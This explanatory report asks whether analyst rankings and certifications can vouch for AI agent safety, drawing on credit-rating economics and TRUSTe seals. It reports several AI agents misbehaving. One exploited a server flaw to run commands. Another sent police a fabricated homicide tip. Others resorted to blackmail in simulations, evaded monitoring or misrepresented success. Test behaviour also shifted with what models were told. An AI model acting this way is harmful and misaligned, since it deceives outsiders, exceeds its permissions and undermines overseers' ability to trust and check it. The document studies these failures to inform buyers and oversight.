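# Can analyst ratings and vendor certifications vouch for the safety of AI agents?

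## What a company needs to know before it trusts an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, changing records or spending money, with little step-by-step human direction. It is built around a language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. The vendor (the company that sells the agent) connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a customer database and writes instructions for it. The model then reads its input, picks an action, reads the result and picks another, until it treats the task as finished.

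Companies that buy AI agents can rarely test them fully. A trial of a few weeks covers a small fraction of the situations an agent will meet in a year, and most buyers have nobody on staff who could design a better trial. So they rely on research firms' rankings, vendors' own claims and certificates posted on web pages. They want evidence of agent safety, which means how rarely an agent takes harmful or unauthorised actions, whether by its own error or because someone manipulated it, and how little damage those actions do.

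### How agents fail

A payroll program with a bug makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, so a tester can find the mistake, fix it and run the program again to confirm the fix. An agent's course of action doesn't exist until the agent runs, so there is much less to inspect beforehand. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a case in which a model called Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. The model then took a series of steps that nobody had written down for a reviewer to check: it found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server.

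Agents also read web pages, emails and attachments written by strangers, and the model takes in that text alongside its instructions. Unlike a payroll program, which does not follow instructions written on an invoice, an agent will sometimes carry out a command that someone has planted in a web page. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection.

An agent's behaviour can also shift whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Model changes are frequent and make commercial sense. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) presents a new small model for jobs such as live customer support and web browsing. It costs about 75% less to run than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, and scored 1620 against the older model's 735 on one benchmark of knowledge work. A vendor would have good reason to switch, but any earlier safety test would then describe a different system. It therefore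 matters exactly which product, version, tools, data and period an assessment covered.

A company needs to know how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software, and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2%. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the coding traffic of Transluce, the AI oversight lab that ran the study, so the rate may not carry over to a bank's customer-service agent. If it did, a company running 1,000 sessions a week would get about 20 severe cases of each kind. A short trial of 50 sessions would have about a 36% chance of missing a problem that occurs in 2% of sessions.

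### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia Police Department asks the public for help with open homicide cases. It wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. There was no witness, and the page gave no description of the perpetrator. The agent left the name and contact fields blank and pressed submit.

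A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip during one of Anthropic's own automated tests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's description of the task, "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The agent therefore had to invent something to do on each page and then do it. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy things, sign up for or log in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but the company conceded that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

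The department's email system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until the company notified them on 7 October. In Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the reporter Sarah Fraser counts 81 days from the tip to the notification and notes that Anthropic knew about the tip for the last nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

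Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the incidents the company had found into four groups. The police form is among those that Claude submitted "when it should not have". Anthropic judged that the cases "had minimal real-world impact" and attributed most of them to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the university server well, but it fits the police tip rather badly because no restriction stood in the agent's way. Anthropic explained the tip differently, saying that the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. It added that its view "may change with further analysis". A note at the end of the report says that Anthropic told the police on 8 October, a day later than the date the police give.

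Such an account has changed before. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

To foresee the false tip, a buyer would have had to ask which actions that reach outsiders the agent can complete without a person's approval. Asking only whether the agent had safety rules would have got a truthful yes. Submitting a web form is one such action, and a buyer who listed them all would probably have noticed that the rules didn't cover it. The buyer would also have had to ask what the agent does about actions that the rules don't mention, whether it works on the live internet, and how soon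 a person reads the logs.

A company also needs to know what enforces the agent's rules. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. According to the company, "several times Claude mistakenly submitted the form instead", because it expected a further confirmation page. A clearer instruction would therefore have helped in Philadelphia, but it would not have fully solved the problem. The alternative is a guardrail, meaning software or rules around a model that block, filter or escalate unsafe inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail that holds every outgoing form until a person approves it works even when the model has misread the page.

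Anthropic has since built tooling of this general kind and reports that it blocked all of the described cases. That is a modest result, because its engineers knew those cases when they built the tooling. The company seems to agree, since it has also switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that besides the police tip, Anthropic's agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form.

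An agent that books travel or handles supplier paperwork uses a browser, encounters forms all day, and works under a quickly written list of prohibitions. These conditions are ordinary, even though no customer would send an agent to random web pages and tell it to improvise.

### The company, the product and the agent in its setting

Buyers tend to confuse three questions: whether the vendor is well run, whether its product is good, and whether the agent will behave safely in the buyer's own setting. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

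Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a decent example. It kept logs, searched them and published embarrassing findings, as a well-run company should, though its nine days of silence count against it. Its models are among the strongest on sale. But nobody could have predicted from how the company was run, or from how strong its models were, that an agent with a browser and an incomplete list of prohibitions would write to the police about a murder.

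The same model can behave very differently in different settings. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 major models from several developers in simulated scenarios. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when that was the way to reach their goals. Those models are now old and the scenarios were artificial, so the results are a poor guide to how often this happens today. But they show why a record of good behaviour in a chat window is weak evidence of how an agent with a goal and an email account will behave.

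Safety tests are the obvious way to learn how an AI agent behaves, and vendors quote them freely. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on tests ("evals") that someone built, and that the claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it".

Even a careful test may not predict how an agent behaves at work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. It used long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas a suspicious buyer would expect them to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct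 purpose of the test moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the rate substantially in the other.

The study doesn't establish that real agents are safer than their scores, because the gap varied between models and OpenAI measured it in its own deployments, not in a customer's. It does show that a score depends partly on how the testers framed the task, so a vendor could probably raise its score by making the purpose of the test plain to the model. A buyer who wants to know how an agent will behave in a particular setting needs evidence from a similar one.

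### Who vouches for agents, and who pays them

An assessor is anyone outside the vendor who examines the product and reports on it. Assessors differ in what they examine and who pays them, and vendors also vouch for themselves. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though every row has exceptions.

| Who vouches | Who usually pays | What they examine | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
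| Analysts, such as Gartner and Forrester | Subscribers, and vendors who buy advice or reprint rights | Vendors' answers and demonstrations, customer references, market position | A ranking of vendors; the full text goes to subscribers and to readers of licensed copies |
| Vendors | The vendor | Their own models and guardrails, in tests they design | Whatever they choose, from long technical reports to a slogan |
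| Accountants | The vendor | The vendor's description of its own controls | A signed report, which customers typically see under a confidentiality agreement |
| Certifiers | The vendor | A product or an organisation, against a written standard | A certificate, often without the findings behind it |
| Insurers | Whoever takes out the policy | The applicant's answers and past losses, sometimes test results | Very little; the customer sees a price and a list of exclusions |
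| Public evaluators, such as government institutes and METR | Governments and donors | Mostly the underlying models, sometimes incidents | Reports, sometimes with redactions |

Attestations and certifications are different, though vendors display both kinds of badge together on their websites. An attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on a company's own description of its controls. SOC 2, the report that business customers most often request from software vendors, is an attestation that mainly covers how a company protects data. A certification is a certifier's formal statement that a product or organisation met a written standard at a given time. AIUC-1, a newer standard written for AI agents, leads to a certification. Accreditation is the approval of an assessor by a body that checks its competence and impartiality. Some firms that issue certificates are not accredited, so a buyer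 can ask who accredited the issuer.

Vendors pay the accountant and the certifier, and some of their money reaches the analyst. People in finance call this arrangement issuer-pays. It gives an assessor a reason to be lenient, since a disappointed vendor can take its business elsewhere. Insurers are different because they lose money when they misjudge a risk they cover. Public evaluators don't depend on the vendor's fee, but they still need its cooperation because they can't read transcripts that the vendor won't hand over.

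Outside reviewers can be useful even before they report anything. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because METR's review prompted it to go back through its files. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said after the police tip came out that it "just underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce does such work, so he isn't neutral about the demand for it, but the METR episode supports his view.

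### What a certificate is worth

Arithmetic can help a buyer judge how much a certificate should change their confidence in an AI agent. The numbers here are invented, but the method applies to any certificate.

Suppose 1,000 vendors sell a certain kind of agent, and 700 of them meet some bar that the buyer cares about. A buyer who picks a vendor blind has a 70% chance of getting a good one. Now a certifier examines all 1,000. It passes 95% of the good vendors, which makes 665, and 10% of the 300 bad ones, which makes 30. Of the 695 vendors that hold a certificate, 665 deserve it:

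665 / (665 + 30) = 0.957, or about 96%.

The certificate is well worth having, because it raises the buyer's confidence that the vendor is good from 70% to about 96%.

Next, suppose the certifier is lax and passes 60% of the bad vendors, with everything else unchanged. Now 180 bad vendors hold the certificate beside the same 665 good ones:

665 / (665 + 180) = 0.787, or about 79%.

More than one in five vendors with the lax certifier's certificate fall short of the bar, even though the certificate looks the same on a vendor's web page as the strict certifier's. A certificate multiplies the odds that a vendor is good by a factor equal to the pass rate for good vendors divided by the pass rate for bad ones. That factor is 9.5 for the strict certifier and about 1.6 for the lax one. If a certifier passed everyone, the factor would be 1, and a buyer would learn nothing from its certificate.

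A certificate's value depends mostly on how many bad vendors the certifier passes. If the strict certifier passed only 80% of the good vendors, a certified vendor would still have a 95% chance of being good. But a buyer can't observe how many bad vendors get through. At best the buyer learns the overall pass rate, which is 84.5% for the lax certifier. A strict certifier would pass the same 84.5% in a market where about 88% of vendors were good, and a certified vendor there would have a better than 98% chance of being good. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to repeat the certifier's work on a sample of vendors and compare the results, which other fields call a back-check.

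These calculations also assume that the certificate covers what the buyer cares about. Suppose it covers how well the vendor runs its company, but the buyer wants to know whether the agent will behave safely in the buyer's own setting. Suppose also that agents from vendors who meet the certificate's standard behave safely there 80% of the time, and agents from other vendors 60% of the time. Without a certificate, the buyer's confidence in the agent is 74%. A certificate from the lax certifier raises it to 76%, and one from the strict certifier to 79%. Even the strict certifier, which assessed vendors very well, adds only five percentage points, because it didn't assess the agent's safety in the buyer's setting.

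## Credit ratings and the economics of seller-paid judgments

Credit ratings may help explain why a certifier would pass bad vendors, a question the arithmetic of certificates leaves open. Rating agencies have graded borrowers for more than a century, and during that time they changed who paid for the grades. There are also good records of which borrowers later failed to repay.

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, which is a loan that investors can trade. The scale runs from AAA down to D, for default. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade. One step on the scale, such as from A to A−, is called a notch.

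### How borrowers came to pay for their own grades

The first credit rating agencies sold books of ratings to investors. John Moody published his ratings of American railroad bonds in 1909, and three competitors had followed him by 1924. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers, the companies that were borrowing, instead of investors. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, attribute this partly to the high-speed photocopier, which let investors read a rating without buying the book.

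Regulators had meanwhile given ratings a second use. From 1936, American national banks could buy only bonds with an investment grade in at least two rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from agencies that it recognised, and other regulators copied the idea. Issuers then needed a grade from one of a few agencies whether or not investors learned anything from it. Some scholars conclude that the agencies sell "regulatory licences", while the older view is that they sell their reputation for accuracy. Jeon and Lovo think there is some truth in both.

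The fee for rating an ordinary corporate bond is small relative to the sum borrowed, roughly $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million issue. How issuers pay the fee matters more than its size. An issuer pays one fee to learn its likely rating, and a further fee if it wants the agency to publish the rating. If it dislikes the rating, it can choose not to have it published, and investors may never hear of it.

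Large-scale trouble came with structured products. A bank pools mortgages or other debts and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top one can get an AAA grade even when most of the loans are weak, as long as they don't all fail together. Roughly 60% of structured products had an AAA grade, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate issues. Those grades depended heavily on assumptions about the economy. Jeon and Lovo note that Fitch's model in 2007 assumed constantly rising house prices and would have broken down if prices fell by 2%.

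Prices did fall, and Moody's alone downgraded 36,346 tranches. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 11,000 downgrades of securities once rated AAA. About 500 tranches dropped more than ten notches, enough to take a security from AAA to below investment grade.

A bad forecast of house prices would explain much of this even if nobody had a conflict of interest. The president of S&P, the other large agency, told Congress that virtually no one had anticipated what happened. So the collapse alone doesn't prove that issuers' money biased the ratings. Economists have worked out several ways it might have, some of which involve no dishonesty.

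### An honest certifier can reveal almost nothing

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, even if it knows much more and never lies. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Imagine 100 sellers whose products have values to a buyer spread evenly from $0 to $100. Buyers can't tell the products apart, but one certifier can. Suppose it publishes each product's exact value. Its most profitable fee is then $25, and only the 50 sellers whose products are worth more than $50 will pay it. The rest sell uncertified for $25, the average value of their products. The certifier earns 50 × $25 = $1,250.

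Now suppose the certifier publishes only whether a product is certified, certifies everyone who pays, and charges just under $50. If buyers assume the worst of any seller without a certificate, every seller pays. Certified products sell for $50, the average value of all 100, and the certifier earns nearly $5,000. The certifier therefore collects almost everything buyers spend, though they learn nothing from the certificates.

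The certifier does have a reason to fail products that do more harm than good, because certifying them would lower the price of every certified product and therefore the fee it can charge. It still has no reason to distinguish a product worth $1 from one worth $99.

Many real labels look like this. *Coarse Grades*, a study of certifiers that report less than they measure, notes that product-safety certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories publish a pass or fail and typically keep the exact test results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for energy use, whereas the EnergyGuide label, compulsory on large appliances, gives the actual energy use and expected cost. Coarse labels also have an innocent explanation. A middling seller who would never pay to publish a score of 73 may well apply for a plain pass, so a coarse label can lead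 more sellers to seek certification and leave the public better informed overall.

Lizzeri's result also takes product quality as given. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, let sellers choose quality and found that a profit-seeking certifier raises it, though not as far as it would rise if buyers could see quality for themselves. The certifier in their model may disclose all or only part of what it knows.

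Competition between certifiers is another possible remedy. In Lizzeri's model, it can lead them to reveal everything, but this result assumes that certifiers report truthfully and buyers draw the right inferences.

### Shopping among honest raters

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so the conflict of interest can't by itself explain why the ratings went wrong thirty years later. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) suggest that what changed was the complexity of the assets being rated. In their model, raters give honest, unbiased forecasts, but sellers introduce bias through ratings shopping, which means asking several raters and showing buyers only the most favourable result.

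Suppose a product deserves a score of 70, and honest raters who don't favor the seller score it with random, normally distributed errors. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10, so about two in three scores land between 60 and 80. A seller who asks two raters and shows only the higher score will show 75.6 on average, because the higher of two independent scores exceeds the true score by an average of the standard deviation divided by √π, which here is 5.6 points. With three raters, the highest score averages 78.5.

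Raters make larger errors on complex products. If their errors have a standard deviation of 2 for a simple product, the higher of two ratings averages 71.1, compared with 81.3 for a complex product with a standard deviation of 20. A seller who can shop for ratings therefore gains from selling something that is hard to assess. The gain is smaller if the raters use the same data and methods, because they tend to make the same mistakes. With a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the higher rating averages 72.8.

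The damage is easier to see with a pass mark of 80 and two products, a bad one that deserves 70 and a good one that deserves 90.

| Raters asked | Bad product gets at least one pass | Good product gets at least one pass | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 29% | 97% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 99.6% | 2.5 |

Shopping among three honest raters cuts that factor by more than half.

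All this requires that the seller can hide the results it dislikes. Issuers of structured products could, and they could block an unwanted rating by withholding the data. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, conceding that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market doesn't know which agencies saw a deal and weren't hired. Ordinary corporate borrowers have much less room to hide results. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond offered publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). They can do so because public companies publish accounts.

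### When a rater gains by inflating

Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption that raters are honest. In their model, a rater privately assesses an investment and then proposes a grade to the issuer. The issuer pays only if it wants the grade published, and no issuer pays to publish a bad one. So a rater that thinks the investment is bad can tell the truth and earn nothing, or call it good and collect the fee. The risk of lying is that the investment defaults, and investors realise the rater lied and ignore its ratings from then on.

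The rater inflates when

fee > e × p × R,

where e is the chance that its bad opinion is correct, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and R is the value of the future business it would lose. Take e = 0.9, p = 5% and R = $10 million (again, invented numbers). The expected cost of lying is $450,000, so a $90,000 fee isn't worth it and a $600,000 fee is. In a boom, when even bad investments rarely default, p might drop to 0.5%. The expected cost is then $45,000, and the $90,000 fee becomes tempting.

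Even this overstates how well reputation works as a safeguard, because the model assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the rater lied or made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues call that assumption "somewhat extreme". If investors could tell only one time in four, the cost of lying would fall by three quarters.

The rater's fee depends on who the investors are. In the model, sophisticated investors see through an inflated grade, while trusting ones take it at face value. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good grade is worth to the issuer and the more the rater can charge for it. Even intelligent investors can be trusting if they have little reason to check. For example, a pension fund manager's pay may barely depend on how the investments turn out, and a rule that allows only highly rated investments makes checking even less worthwhile.

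A second rater pushes fees down, because a second good grade adds less than the first, and lower fees weaken the temptation to inflate grades. But each rater also has less future business to protect, and the issuer can shop for the better grade. For a broad range of assumptions, Bolton and colleagues find that a market with two raters works worse than a market with one, despite the extra information that two opinions could provide. Lizzeri reached a more hopeful view of competition because nobody in his model lies and no buyer is naive. Where many buyers only check that a certificate exists, Bolton and colleagues' model is probably the better guide.

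Rating agencies answer that inflating grades would destroy their business, because it depends entirely on their reputation. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests that argument in a model where a single agency rates both simple and complex products. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. An agency that earns most of its money from simple products has a lot to lose if investors catch it inflating a complex product's rating. Once complex products dominate its income, it is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. The result can be a cycle in which an agency reports accurately for years, earns trust, and then exploits that trust by inflating ratings.

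Concern for reputation can also distort ratings, even without a fee. In a VoxEU column, Mariano argues that caring about reputation is different from caring about reliable ratings. An agency has both public information and private information from its own analysts. If the two conflict, an agency that mainly wants to look competent may be tempted to follow the public information, and then its private information never reaches investors.

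### What happened to the grades

The cleanest evidence on whether ratings depend on who pays comes from the early 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

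S&P's grades rose only for bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This suggests inflation, because a general correction of grades that had been too harsh would be unlikely to raise only those bonds. The effect is real but modest, and a rise of a fifth of a category can't by itself explain the collapse of 2008.

Becker and Milbourn studied the effect of adding competition. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, and it grew much faster in some industries than in others. They asked whether ratings from Moody's and S&P changed more where Fitch grew more. A typical difference in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) was associated with company ratings 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to about one company in five gaining a notch. When they compared each company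 with itself over time, the figure was closer to one in nine.

They also found that where Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. The investment-grade cutoff had become much less informative about default risk.

But Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, and something else about them could have affected both its share and the grades. Becker and Milbourn checked several possibilities. They found, for instance, that Fitch's growth was unrelated to demand for debt. Accounting figures also predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries weren't simply harder to judge. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) treated unobserved industry effects differently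 and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of grades. Insurance is another counterexample, because when S&P started rating insurers, a market that one agency had had to itself, it applied stricter standards than the incumbent. Whether competition inflates ratings of ordinary companies is therefore unsettled.

The evidence on structured products is more damaging. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data that one large agency had used to rate 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debts sold in tranches. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency's own model would have graded AAA with the share that received that grade. The actual share was 12.1 percentage points larger on average, and 84% of the adjustments were upward.

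An analyst may have good reasons to depart from a model, which might miss a deal's insurance or its manager's experience. Griffin and Tang found that such factors didn't explain the adjustments, which were larger when the model supported a smaller AAA share. Their earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009), sorted deals into five groups by that share. In the lowest group, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the deal, and the agency gave it to 69.4%. In the top group, the model supported about 85%, and the agency added almost nothing. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

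The agency also failed to follow its own published standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA. Given both problems, Griffin and Tang conclude that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. They estimate the effect on prices at about $86 billion across the 916 deals.

None of this proves bad faith. The SEC reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails and found a few embarrassing ones, the best known being an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But the pattern in the adjustments is what one would expect if analysts were working towards a target. The firms that put deals together had free access to the agencies' software, and a deal typically couldn't go ahead without a minimum grade. The customers were also few and powerful. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample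 in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime mortgage deals.

Researchers disagree about whether shopping or leniency did more damage. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that the issuer had hidden a worse opinion. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, looked at defaults and found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. They also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. That looks like catering, where agencies relax their standards to keep a customer. If they are right, a second certificate from a competing assessor may be worth much less than a buyer would think.

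### The case for letting issuers pay

Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds proved far more reliable than ratings of CDOs, even though issuers paid for both. Default rates on either side of a rating cutoff differed by a factor of 7.7, which gave investors a lot of information free of charge. Moody's and S&P rated the same large companies year after year, and outsiders could check their work against published accounts. Becker and Milbourn cite earlier research which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest from 1997 to 2002. Mathis and colleagues would predict roughly this for agencies that still earned most of their money from simple products.

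The investor-pays model also has problems. Subscribers share the ratings they buy, so an agency may not earn enough to do the work well. Investors aren't neutral either, since a bondholder may not want the bond's grade cut. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, compared the alternatives and concluded that issuer-pays gives the market a stronger and less biased signal. It added that even for mortgage securities and CDOs in 2008 and 2009, those with lower grades had higher default rates over ten years.

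That defence is true, but ratings can get the order right and still badly understate the risk. Suppose AAA tranches defaulted 10% of the time, A tranches 30% and BBB tranches 50%. The order would be perfect, but a pension fund that had taken AAA to mean nearly riskless would still be in serious trouble. A buyer choosing between two products needs only the order, but a buyer deciding whether a product is safe enough needs to know how risky it is, and rating inflation mostly hurts the second buyer.

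Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, accept that issuers will always distort the published ratings somewhat by hiding grades they dislike, but argue that reputation otherwise keeps ratings sound. They put more of the blame on regulators, who made banks and funds hold highly rated securities and so created a demand for high grades in themselves. The aftermath of 2008 gives this view some support, because the large agencies lost much of their reputation but kept most of their power. That would be odd if customers had been paying only for the reputation.

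### Reforms after 2008

New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, acted first, reaching a 2008 agreement with the three main agencies that issuers would pay for a rating upfront, whatever the grade. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings. It doesn't stop issuers from shopping for ratings, since they can still keep a bad one unpublished, so Bolton and colleagues would also make agencies disclose every rating an issuer requests. They warn that any flat fee gives a rater less reason to do careful work, so somebody would have to oversee its methods.

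In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to curb the regulatory demand for ratings by requiring federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of creditworthiness. Jeon and Lovo expected this to reduce demand without ending it, because private contracts and funds' investment guidelines also rely on ratings.

The act's boldest idea was to stop issuers from choosing their rater. An issuer of a structured product would ask a board for an initial rating, and the board would pick the agency. The issuer would still pay, but an agency could no longer win business by giving generous ratings. Small agencies could also build a record. Mathis and colleagues had proposed a similar system called "platform-pays", in which a central platform stands between issuer and rater. The weak point was that an issuer could still shop for additional ratings.

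Congress told the SEC to study having a board assign rating agencies, and then to set up such a system unless it found a better one. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never created the board, so the best evidence on assigned assessors comes from elsewhere, notably an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. The SEC had also tried to widen the market by recognising seven more agencies between 2003 and 2008, but this did little to reduce the dominance of the big three.

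Issuers still choose and pay their raters. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings are inflated when issuers shop for favorable ones, but doubts that banning issuer-pay would fix them. He argues that a ban would remove one incentive for inaccurate ratings without giving raters an incentive to be accurate. He thinks revenue from investors might provide that incentive.

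### How well the models fit AI agents

AI agents are complex products in the sense that matters for ratings shopping, because honest assessors can easily disagree about them. For example, Hsu and Arnesen found that a model's score changed substantially depending on what the testers told it about the test's purpose. A vendor can also commission several assessments and publish only one, and outsiders have no way of knowing how many there were.

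Many of the buyers are "trusting" in Bolton and colleagues' sense. A purchasing department that needs a certificate on file behaves much like a fund that needs an AAA rating. But regulators created much of the demand for credit ratings, whereas the demand for agent certificates comes mostly from customers, who can change their minds more quickly than regulators can.

The assessors' other income probably matters a lot. A large accounting firm that signs reports on AI companies earns most of its money elsewhere and has a lot to lose from a scandal, as Arthur Andersen did when its client Enron collapsed. A specialist that certifies only agents (the company behind AIUC-1 invites comparison with a rating agency) is closer to a rating agency that earns most of its income from complex products. Such a firm may well be strict at first, while it builds its reputation, but in the cycle that Mathis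 and colleagues describe, early strictness is poor evidence that a firm will stay strict.

The condition that losses are rare applies least well to agents. Bond defaults are infrequent and can come ten or twenty years after the first rating, so investors learn slowly whether a rater was any good. Agents fail much more often. At the rates Zhang found in coding sessions, a customer who used an agent heavily would have evidence of its certifier's quality within weeks. But disasters are still rare, and everyday failures don't become public the way defaults do. Even Anthropic was slow to notice the false police tip in its own logs. Reputation could discipline agent certifiers faster than it disciplined bond raters, but only if customers look for failures and tell each other about them.

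Repeat observations are also scarcer than the number of sessions suggests. A bond's terms mostly stay the same after an agency rates it, but a vendor may replace an agent's model a few months after the assessment. Buyers can then learn little from the new version's failures about how well the assessor judged the old one. Agent assessments also lack a common scale. Economists could show that the rating agencies were wrong because AAA was supposed to mean a particular default rate, but they can't test a certificate this way if it implies no failure rate.

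Two differences favour the buyer. Vendors can improve an agent to pass, so a demanding certifier can make the products better as well as sort them. Outsiders can also often open an account and test an agent without the vendor's approval, much as Moody's and S&P rate corporate bonds that nobody paid them to rate. They won't see a particular customer's setup, but they make an unfavourable result harder to hide. A buyer can also guard against hidden results by asking the vendor how many assessors have examined the agent and requesting all of their reports.

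## TRUSTe privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites paid to display a TRUSTe seal, a small logo beside the privacy policy or sign-up form. In the most thorough study of a technology trust badge, the economist Benjamin Edelman later compared sites that had the seal with half a million that didn't, using safety tests that no site had asked for.

### What the seal promised

TRUSTe began issuing seals in June 1997 as a non-profit founded by an industry consortium and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. It originally planned three icons, for good, acceptable and bad privacy policies. A commentator quoted in *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008) recalled that no site wanted to post the bad one. TRUSTe settled on a single badge, which meant that a site had a privacy policy and, as far as TRUSTe knew, hadn't violated it. Lizzeri's model predicts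 a minimal pass mark like this, though here the sites' dislike of low grades seems to have been enough to produce it.

TRUSTe required more of its licensed sites from December 1998. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), a report to Congress from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection agency, describes the terms. Sites had to tell users what data they collected, offer some choice over its use, give users access to it and keep it secure. TRUSTe watched for changes in privacy statements and planted traceable identities in sites' databases to check whether the sites honoured requests to be removed. It could also send in an outside auditor if it suspected a breach. The FTC called such schemes encouraging and told Congress that a general law on online privacy was not yet appropriate.

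TRUSTe did most of that checking after a site already had a seal. Before granting one, it relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, according to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009). TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict what software a site could install on a visitor's computer or how many emails it could send.

Sites paid TRUSTe an annual fee that rose with their revenue. Edelman gives the maximum as $7,999, and Connolly gives a range of $500 to $25,000. Microsoft and AOL, two of the companies TRUSTe certified, also sponsored it. TRUSTe's chief executive acknowledged commercial limits on its standard, saying companies would not join if they had to get every user's consent for any use of personal data.

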